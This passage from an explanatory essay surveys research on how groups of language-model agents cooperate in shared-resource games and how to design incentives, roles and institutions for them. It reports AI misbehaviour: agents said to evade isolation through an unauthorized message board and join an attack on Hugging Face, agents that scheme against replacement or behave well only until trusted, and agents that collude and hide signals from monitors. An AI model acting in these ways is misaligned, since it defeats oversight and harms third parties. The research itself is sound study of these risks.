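Groups of three did worse in 11 of the 12 combinations when their instructions said that every relation was neutral than when the instructions left this statement out. A possible explanation is that people seldom say they feel neutral about a colleague unless something is wrong, and the models may have learned this association.

Relations also made some groups worse at finding the correct answer. In another experiment, three different models answered a multiple-choice question, saw each other's answers and could revise their own twice. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the final majority answer was less accurate with positive relations than with no stated relations.

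One team, made up of LLaMA, Qwen and Mixtral models, shows how agreement and accuracy can diverge. For every 100 questions on which its members disagreed at first, the results were roughly:

| Influence | All agree on the right answer | All agree on a wrong answer | Still disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 23 | 11 | 66 |
| Positive | 45 | 32 | 23 |

The positive team agreed on the right answer more often than the negative team, but it also agreed on a wrong one about three times as often. Unanimous answers were correct 67% of the time for the negative team and 58% for the positive team. Deference can help agents limit their catches together, but it can also lead them all to abandon a correct answer.

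Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that relations have an effect of their own, because the models, tasks and order of discussion stayed fixed. But the experimenters supplied the relations as descriptions, and no agent had learned from experience whether another was reliable. Theories of relational autonomy concern ties that form a person over years, whereas an instruction to trust someone mainly tells an agent how to act.

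### Paying to prevent a disaster that cannot happen

Several of these studies found that groups of agents running the same model cooperate under some conditions, but these agents may be following a habit and ignoring the stakes. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) distinguished habit from response to the stakes in 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

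Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

If everyone pays an equal share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each expects to keep (1 − p) × 40, which is 36 at a risk of 10% and 4 at 90%. The group therefore does better by paying only when the risk is above 50%. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

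In groups of identical copies, every model except Grok paid close to 20 units per player at all levels of risk above zero. Grok paid far more than its share. These payments alone do not show that the models ignored the risk, because a very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything. But four of the five models also paid when the risk was zero, when paying could only make everyone poorer.

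Concern for the others cannot explain why agents paid when the risk was zero, since the others gained nothing from it. Reasoning as near-copies of one another cannot explain it either, because even six agents who always make the same choice do best at zero risk if they all pay nothing.

The original instructions did not tell players what to aim for, so Huynh and colleagues tried a neutrally worded version that told each player that only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows average payments per player.

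| Model | No risk, original instructions | No risk, own payoff | 10% risk, own payoff | 90% risk, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With neutral wording but no stated goal, most models still paid at zero risk, so it was the goal rather than the wording that reduced payments. This challenges the assumption that an agent brings fixed preferences to a game. Claude and Gemini seemed to prefer cooperation at zero risk, but this apparent preference almost disappeared when the instructions supplied a goal. Even with the goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna changed from paying little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk.

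The models also did not always act on what they could work out. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified correctly which course had the higher average payoff, and their answers changed with the risk, but their payments hardly changed.

#### Other partners

Huynh and colleagues next placed a single model beside five scripted players. If the others never pay, one player cannot reach 120, and if the others always pay 4, they reach it without help, so in both cases the best choice is to pay nothing. The models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the equal share happened to be the best choice.

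The models did respond to their partners, though. When partners always paid the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments for every model except Grok, while risk explained almost none. Qwen and Grok kept paying substantial amounts after the result was certain. An agent might reasonably pay at first to find out what the others will do, but that doesn't explain these later payments.

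Mixed groups revealed a weakness that did not appear in groups of copies. Gemini's groups always reached the target, with almost every player paying exactly 2 units a round. Qwen usually paid 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. When one Qwen agent replaced one of the six Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok agents could still reach the target with a Qwen agent because they paid more than they needed to. Testing Gemini alone would not have predicted the failure, which came from Qwen's habit of paying nothing in the last round combined with a Gemini rule that left no margin for error.

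Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents that copy whichever model earns more. When the whole population was one group of six, Qwen did best, because within a group whoever contributes less keeps more. At 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. When groups of six formed at random from a population of 30, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. This is compatible with the decline that Willis and colleagues found in larger groups, because Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept each group at six.

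This experiment comes closest to distinguishing a model's disposition from its circumstances because it varies the stakes, the partners and the instructions separately. Most of the models strongly tended to contribute an equal share, but the results don't show why. The models may treat an equal split as the obvious solution, or their training may have rewarded them for doing their part.

### Limits of the experiments

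Language models may have encountered these games in their training texts, which include many accounts of fisheries and public goods. Gupta and colleagues warn that a model shown the payoffs may repeat a strategy from those texts instead of reasoning about the case. In their simulation, agents receive no payoff formula and must learn from their harvests and from how others fare. Familiarity with the games could make a model look more cooperative than it would be in a new situation, or lead it to reproduce a story's tragic ending.

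Most groups consisted of copies of one model, and results from such groups can be misleading, as the mixed groups in the collective-risk game show. A few lines of instructions set the agents' attitudes and powers. The games lasted 10 to 24 rounds, often with only five or ten runs per condition, so they give little idea of what agents would do over months with a resource that people rely on. Many of the 2026 studies used small, inexpensive models, which are likely to run in large numbers, but the results may not apply to the most capable models.

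Several of the experiments also prevented the agents from communicating. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through an unauthorized message board in July 2026 and acted together in an attack on the company Hugging Face. Tests that assume agents will stay separate may therefore fail to predict what they do when they find a way to communicate.

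## How to design agents for shared environments (from 2020)

In 2020 Allan Dafoe and colleagues proposed "cooperative AI", a research programme on how to build agents that will share an environment with others. It draws on game theory, social choice and the study of multi-agent systems. Testing agents one at a time, as OpenAI meant to do in July 2026, does not show how to build such agents. The designs researchers have suggested since 2020 vary widely, mainly in how much of the individual rational agent they keep.

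Some proposals adjust the agent's incentives but otherwise leave it unchanged. Some replace its preferences with the standards of a social role, and some give it explicit norms and messages that other agents can check. Others focus mainly on the institutions around the agent.

The lake from the GovSim discussion makes these designs easier to compare. It holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, the stock doubles each month, and five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. Suppose each agent works for a different owner, and one takes 20 tonnes one month while the others take 10. That leaves 40 tonnes, which grow to 80. To restore the stock to 100, the agents must leave 50 tonnes the next month, so they can take only 6 each.

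| | First month | Second month | Total | Compared with honest fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offender | 20 | 6 | 26 | +6 |
| Each of the other four | 10 | 6 | 16 | −4 |

The offender gains 6 tonnes and the others lose 16 between them. If all five went back to taking 10 each, the stock would fall from 80 to 60 and then to 20.

### Adjusting the incentives

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) keep nearly all of the rational agent model. They consider systems in which a supervisor divides up a task, gives the parts to other agents and combines the results. In economics, the principal is the one who delegates the work and the agent is the one who does it. Problems arise when the agent knows things the principal does not and has different goals. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal intended and what happens.

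Economists distinguish two versions of the problem. In moral hazard, the agent's actions are hidden, as when a miner shirks underground. In adverse selection, the agent hides relevant information before the deal, as when a seller conceals that a used car is defective.

In Rauba and colleagues' example of moral hazard, a mine owner never sees her miner work. He finds gold two times in three if he works hard and one time in three if he shirks. The mine earns $2,000 when he finds gold and $500 when he doesn't. With a fixed wage the miner shirks, so the owner sets the wage at zero and expects to make $1,000. Rauba and colleagues calculate that a bonus of $100 for each find is enough to make him work hard, which raises the owner's expected profit to 2/3 × $1,900 + 1/3 × $500, or about $1,433.

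Software agents also have information that their supervisor lacks. A supervising model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it cannot review everything its sub-agents have read and written. Nobody can reliably infer an agent's aims from its parameters, and its stated reason for a decision may not be the real one. Checking every step would also remove most of the benefit of delegating.

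A system's designer can respond with two kinds of rule. A decision rule limits what can happen, and a transfer rule rewards or penalizes what happens. At the lake, a decision rule might be a gate that lets no agent land more than 10 tonnes, and a transfer rule might be a fine.

If the chance of detection is q, a fine F deters overfishing when

q × F > 6

If the harbour catches every offender, the fine must exceed the value of 6 tonnes of fish. If it catches half of them, the fine must exceed the value of 12 tonnes, and if it catches one in ten, the value of 60 tonnes, which is six months' honest catch. An owner may not be able to pay that much. The harbour could ask for a deposit, but one that large would exclude small owners.

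#### Where incentives fall short

A common objection is that language models are not rational enough for such calculations. Rauba and colleagues reply that economists use utility maximization as a deliberate simplification, and that it may describe these models better than it describes people, because developers train them to optimize an objective. But that training does not guarantee that a model will maximize the objective afterwards. In the collective-risk games described earlier, most models paid about the same whether the risk of disaster was low or high. If an agent is equally insensitive to fines, a larger fine would not deter it.

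A fine must also take away something the agent wants. The mine's owner can safely assume that the miner wants money. Rauba and colleagues worry most about agents that scheme, or secretly pursue their own goals, such as avoiding replacement. They classify hidden misbehavior as moral hazard, and behaving well only until trusted as adverse selection. These labels connect scheming to a large literature on remedies. But a designer who doesn't know an agent's goal cannot calculate what penalty would outweigh it.

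It may also be unclear which agent is responsible. If the harbour can see only that the stock has fallen to 80 tonnes, it could fine all five agents more than 6 each. The fines would deter any single offender, but they would also punish the other four agents, which have already lost fish. If a cold spring caused the fall, the fines would punish all five even though none was at fault.

The harbour could rely on witnesses instead, but they may collude with the offender. If the fine is 13 and only one other agent saw the extra catch, the offender would pay that witness almost 13 to keep quiet. If the harbour gives the witness the whole fine, the offender can't profitably offer more, but a false accusation earns more than a month of fishing does.

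### Replacing preferences with a role

An agent that wanted to fish responsibly would need no fine. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that designers should give agents standards of this kind instead of trying to satisfy people's preferences. Alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. They object to four ideas that are common in it:

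- People act roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
- A system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

The first idea has problems similar to those that Simon and the critics of purified preferences raised. A well-known defence of the second is that an agent with incoherent preferences will lose money. Suppose a woman has a teaching job and cannot rank it against a nursing job. Someone offers her the nursing job in exchange, then offers her the teaching job back with $1,000 less pay. If neither exchange seems to leave her worse off, she may accept both and end up in her old job with a pay cut.

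Johan Gustafsson (2022) used arguments of this kind to defend completeness. But Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen showed that she can protect herself without ranking the two jobs if she never accepts something worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the teaching job at full pay, so she refuses it at lower pay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an agent can be rational without having complete preferences.

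Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a possible advantage in incomplete preferences. Suppose an assistant maximizes its total reward, and earns 10 for booking a hotel and 2 for filling in a tax form. It has a reason to steer its user towards hotels. If its preferences did not rank one sequence of tasks against another, it would still do each task well but would have no reason to influence which came next. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into systems at scale.

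#### Preferences as evidence

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which ones they will choose, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the program scores highly. Developers often describe this as aligning the chatbot with human preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this description is mistaken. The people comparing the answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would want for themselves. Their choices are evidence about a standard, and the chatbot learns that standard. So this method already trains chatbots for a role, even if developers describe it differently.

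They propose that a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume that it knows what the user wants. When she faces a hard choice, such as between two careers, it helps her understand the options without pretending that one is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm other people for her. Under this ideal, the user's preferences no longer settle what the assistant should do.

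Suppose the harbour at the lake cannot collect any fines. An agent that only maximizes its owner's income will take 20 tonnes, because the larger catch leaves her 6 tonnes better off. A good assistant will take 10 even if nobody is watching, because the other owners would each lose 4 tonnes if it took 10 more.

A role standard can also cover cases that the written rules miss. If disease reduces the stock to 90 tonnes, five agents that each take their permitted 10 will leave 40, which will grow to only 80. None has broken the rule, so none can be fined. An agent that understands its role as keeping the fishery going would take 8, and if all five did so, they would leave the necessary 50.

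Owners can evade a role standard because they choose their agents. An owner whose assistant refuses to overfish can replace it with one that will, and gain 6 tonnes each time the new assistant overfishes undetected. Willis and colleagues' simulated users did something similar when they copied whoever had earned more. A role standard therefore protects the lake only if most developers adopt it or the harbour admits only agents that follow it.

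#### Different roles, different standards

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) explain why one standard will not suit every role. They describe four functions that a relationship can serve:

- Care: helping people because they need it, without expecting repayment.
- Transaction: exchanging benefits and keeping track of them.
- Hierarchy: coordinating people who have unequal authority.
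- Mating: finding and keeping sexual partners.

People expect different combinations of these from parents, friends, employers and shopkeepers, so they judge the same act differently depending on who does it. A parent who does not feed a hungry child does something terrible, but a restaurant owner who does not feed someone who cannot pay may do nothing wrong. Similarly, when a lonely user asks a chatbot for support, a mathematics tutor can reasonably change the subject, but an app that screens people for mental health problems cannot.

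At the lake, suppose one agent fishes for a village that has run out of food. Under a norm of care, the other four might each give up 1 tonne so that the village's agent could take 14. Under a norm of transaction, they might lend it those 4 tonnes instead. Either way, the total catch stays at 50 tonnes, so the lake is safe. The harbour therefore cannot tell from a catch of 14 tonnes alone whether the agent has done anything wrong.

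Earp and colleagues stress that they model the norms people have without judging whether those norms are good. Existing norms can be oppressive. Many people once expected wives to behave like Hill's Deferential Wife, and a designer who copied that expectation into an AI companion would help preserve it. Earp and colleagues also point out that a relationship between a person and a chatbot includes a third party, the company that provides the chatbot. If the maker of a fishing agent earns a commission on every tonne, it has a reason to set a loose standard.

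#### Who writes the standards

A system that satisfied everyone's combined preferences might seem fairer than one that follows somebody's standards. The usual argument for it relies on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the system's, obey the axioms of expected utility, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

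U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Suppose four owners at the lake get a utility of 1 from each tonne and the fifth gets 2. With equal weights, dividing the 50 tonnes equally gives a total utility of 4 × 10 + 20 = 60, while giving them all to the fifth owner gives 100, so the system would give her everything. To justify this, someone would have to show that a tonne is really worth twice as much to her as to the others, which cannot be done with utilities derived from choices.

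Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that this calculation would be extremely hard to do for all of humanity. Even if a single system could manage it, they expect that leaving decisions to many people and systems would be considerably more efficient. They also doubt that any company or government would build a system impartial towards everyone. They recommend that the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of system. They would sometimes give one group more say than it would have in a majority vote. For example, copyright holders could have a veto over a chatbot reproducing their stories, even though most users might enjoy it.

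If negotiations fail, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that agents could follow the norms people would have agreed to. Where one person's system hardly affects anyone else, each person can use her own. The researchers expect agreement to be most needed where systems seriously harm others, and they hope people will at least agree on minimal safety standards.

A shared environment is one of these hard cases, because every catch affects the other owners. They might agree on a minimal standard, such as always leaving 50 tonnes, without agreeing on anyone's share. But each agent would then have a reason to fish before the others. It's also unclear who should take part in the negotiations. People downstream may depend on fish from the lake but own no agent, so the five owners could reach an agreement that suits them all but leaves these people worse off.

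### Roles and messages that others can check

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, object that most work on AI agents considers them one at a time, although any real environment already contains other agents. They want designers to draw on more than three decades of research on groups of software agents. They write that current agents based on language models have no explicit norms or roles, no way of negotiating and no record of whom to trust, and that these agents communicate in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous.

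Many older agents kept explicit lists of their beliefs, their desires and the intentions they had committed to. This made them less flexible but easier to check. A language model might book suitable flights for one conference, then book a flight home from the next on the morning of the last day because it was on sale. An agent with the explicit goal of attending every session could reject that booking. Dignum and Dignum suggest starting with an agent of the older kind that uses a language model for particular steps and checks the results.

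They make a similar case for messages with fixed meanings. Suppose a man wants to avoid a visitor to his university, and his agent asks the host's agent when she will arrive. He wants an answer only if the host's agent already knows. If the host's agent works in ordinary language, it might try to help by asking the visitor, and tell her who wanted to know. In older systems, "tell me if you know" and "find out for me" are different types of message, so this mistake is easier to avoid.

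At the lake, each agent could send a formal commitment to take no more than 10 tonnes. A simple program could compare these commitments with the landing records. Even if nobody can collect a fine, the others can stop cooperating with an agent that breaks its word. Suppose the agents tell each other where the fish are, which saves each of them the equivalent of 1 tonne a month. If the others stopped sharing this information with an offender for seven months, it would lose the equivalent of 7 tonnes, more than the 6 it gained.

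A fixed format ensures that everyone understands a message the same way, but not that the message is true. An agent can report a catch of 10 tonnes in the correct format after taking 20, so the harbour still needs to weigh the catch itself. Agents may also communicate outside the official system, as OpenAI's agents did.

This approach lets each agent keep its own goals but changes the assumption that agents choose individually. An agent no longer has to treat the others' actions as outside its control, because it can ask them for commitments and make its own commitments depend on theirs.

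#### The owner's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, add that designers should decide what role the user plays. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers let it work without the user, which differs from any philosophical sense of the word. The user can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, in order of increasing agent autonomy. A highly capable agent can still have little autonomy if it must ask before every step.

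But human approval does not always protect other people. If the fishing agent must ask its owner before taking more than 10 tonnes, the owner has a reason to say yes, because she gains 6. Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves. The harbour could use these to admit only agents that need the harbour's approval as well as the owner's for a larger catch.

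### Building the institution

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that designers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They compare training from human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that this one-to-one method can work for billions of agents. Human societies rely on courts, markets and bureaucracies instead. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, regardless of who fills them.

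In the market experiments, a well-designed auction achieved most of the possible gains even with random traders, which partly supports this view. But this happened only when the traders did not trade at a loss. A court similarly needs judges who refuse bribes, so designers cannot ignore what the agents are like.

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose a "governance graph" that specifies who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a cost, and how to record and review evidence. It includes prizes, sanctions and roles for enforcers, all meant to make following the rules each agent's best response. Like Rauba and colleagues, they still assume rational agents, but they replace a single supervisor with public rules and several enforcers. They therefore face the same problem of how large a fine must be and who can collect it.

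#### Collusion by agents that obey the rules

Pierucci and colleagues also warn that agents may each pass every individual test and still collude as a group. Suppose the five agents normally land 50 tonnes and sell them for $1,000 a tonne, earning $50,000. If they land only 30 tonnes, or 6 each, the price rises to $2,000 a tonne and they earn $60,000. Each agent is well below its limit of 10 tonnes, so an inspector who checks them one by one will find no violations, even though customers pay twice as much per tonne and get less fish.

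An institution can watch for this by comparing total catches and prices over time, which testing a single agent would not cover. A companion paper applies the governance graph to a similar market, where agents choose how much to sell. However, Pierucci and colleagues note that agents can hide signals to each other in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions, so a monitor might miss the agreement itself.

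#### When a fine cannot be enforced

Fines are harder to enforce against software than against people. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that owners can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new identity, which weakens both sanctions and reputations. At the lake, an owner could delete the offending agent before the harbour fined it and start another the next day. Törnberg proposes holding identifiable people or organizations responsible, and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it used.

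The harbour could therefore give fishing licences to owners and suspend an owner whose agent overfishes. A new agent would not get her a new licence. Suppose the suspension lasts two months and the other four agents share her quota:

| | First month | Second month | Third month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offender | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Each of the other four | 10 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 30 |

With honest fishing, everyone would have caught 30 tonnes in three months. The offender loses 10 tonnes and the others lose nothing, without the harbour collecting a fine. Because an undetected offender gains 6 tonnes, this suspension deters overfishing whenever the chance of detection is above 6/16, or 37.5%. The harbour only has to control who lands fish, which it could not do if the owner could land her catch elsewhere or get a second licence under another name.

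#### Deciding who is responsible

Even with licences, it may be unclear who is at fault. The owner may say that she told her agent to obey the limit, the developer may blame her instructions, and the harbour's scales may have been faulty. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, treat accountability as a relation between someone who must explain what they did and someone entitled to ask. Following earlier work on public administration, they divide the process into three phases: the agent gives its account, the other party questions it, and the other party reaches a judgment.

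They want software agents to take part in this process. An agent that recorded the scale's readings could show that it had stopped at what it thought was 10 tonnes. This fits well with Törnberg's proposal, since the agent can provide the explanation while its owner bears the penalty.

Cranefield and Oren also list remedies other than punishment. The offender could undo the harm: if it returns 10 tonnes of live fish to the lake before they breed, the stock recovers to 100 and the others lose nothing. It could instead compensate the other four agents with 4 tonnes each, which would leave it with 10 tonnes over two months instead of the 20 it would have had by keeping to its share. A third remedy is to prevent a repetition, for example by repairing the scales if they were at fault. A fine would not help in that case, because the agent never intended to take more than its share.

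#### Conformity and capture

Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake. Suppose the lake holds 90 tonnes, but all five agents estimate 110. To leave 50, they take 60 between them, or 12 each. They actually leave 30, and the stock grows back to only 60. People at the harbour might trust the estimate because five agents agreed on it, but that agreement is little better evidence than one agent's opinion.

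Törnberg recommends using agents from different owners and, where possible, different model families, and recording each agent's judgment before it sees the others'. If independent estimates were 88, 90, 91, 92 and 110 tonnes, the harbour could use the middle one, 91. The agents would then take 41 tonnes in total and leave 49, which would grow to 98.

Törnberg's main example comes from science. He suggests a journal in which owners of research agents earn credits when their agents review papers and spend them to submit papers. He warns that agents might write superficial reviews or collude, and that promoting reviewers for past performance could encourage conformity and concentrate power. His remedies include reviewing the reviews and allowing independent appeals. If agents at the lake earned their quota by inspecting each other, two of them could likewise approve each other's catches without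 looking.

Someone also has to check the inspectors. Evans and colleagues propose that governments run AI systems with explicit values, such as transparency and due process, to check the systems used by companies and other branches of government. Those systems would check them in return. For example, a labour department's system might examine a company's hiring program for discrimination. Such checks are less useful if the systems share a model or depend on the same supplier. The proposal also does not settle who chooses the values.

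Törnberg thinks people must keep authority over the purposes of a group of agents and the risks it may take, and must answer to those affected. The agents can decide how to pursue those purposes. At the lake, they could change how they schedule inspections but could not lower the 50 tonnes they must leave. People, including those downstream who own no agent, would decide whether to change that amount.

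### Trying the designs out

These proposals rest mostly on theory, studies of human institutions and small experiments. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no group of agents is yet a full society. In their view, a society needs members with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and enough members interacting for long enough to produce patterns that nobody could predict from a single agent. A team of agents that write, run and review one program does not qualify because they all serve the same goal.

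Rules that work in small groups may also fail in larger ones. Lee and colleagues give the example of a turn-taking rule, which a few agents might follow but many could defeat by flooding the channel with messages. Governments and companies therefore have little direct evidence of how any of these designs would work at the scale they expect.

Törnberg proposes giving matched groups of agents different rules and comparing the results, and describes MoltJournal, a journal for research agents, as a place to do this. Researchers could test the lake in the same way, running the same five agents with a fine, instructions to act as good assistants, checkable commitments, or licences that the harbour can suspend. They could then let owners replace their agents after an offence. If the calculations above are right, the fine should no longer deter overfishing, but the suspension still should.

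A simulation of this kind would leave out some of what owners might do, such as moving their agents to a lake with weaker rules or lobbying the harbour to raise their quotas. Groups of people in Ostrom's laboratory used fines best when they had agreed on them first, but nobody yet knows whether agents would keep such an agreement after their owners had replaced half of them.
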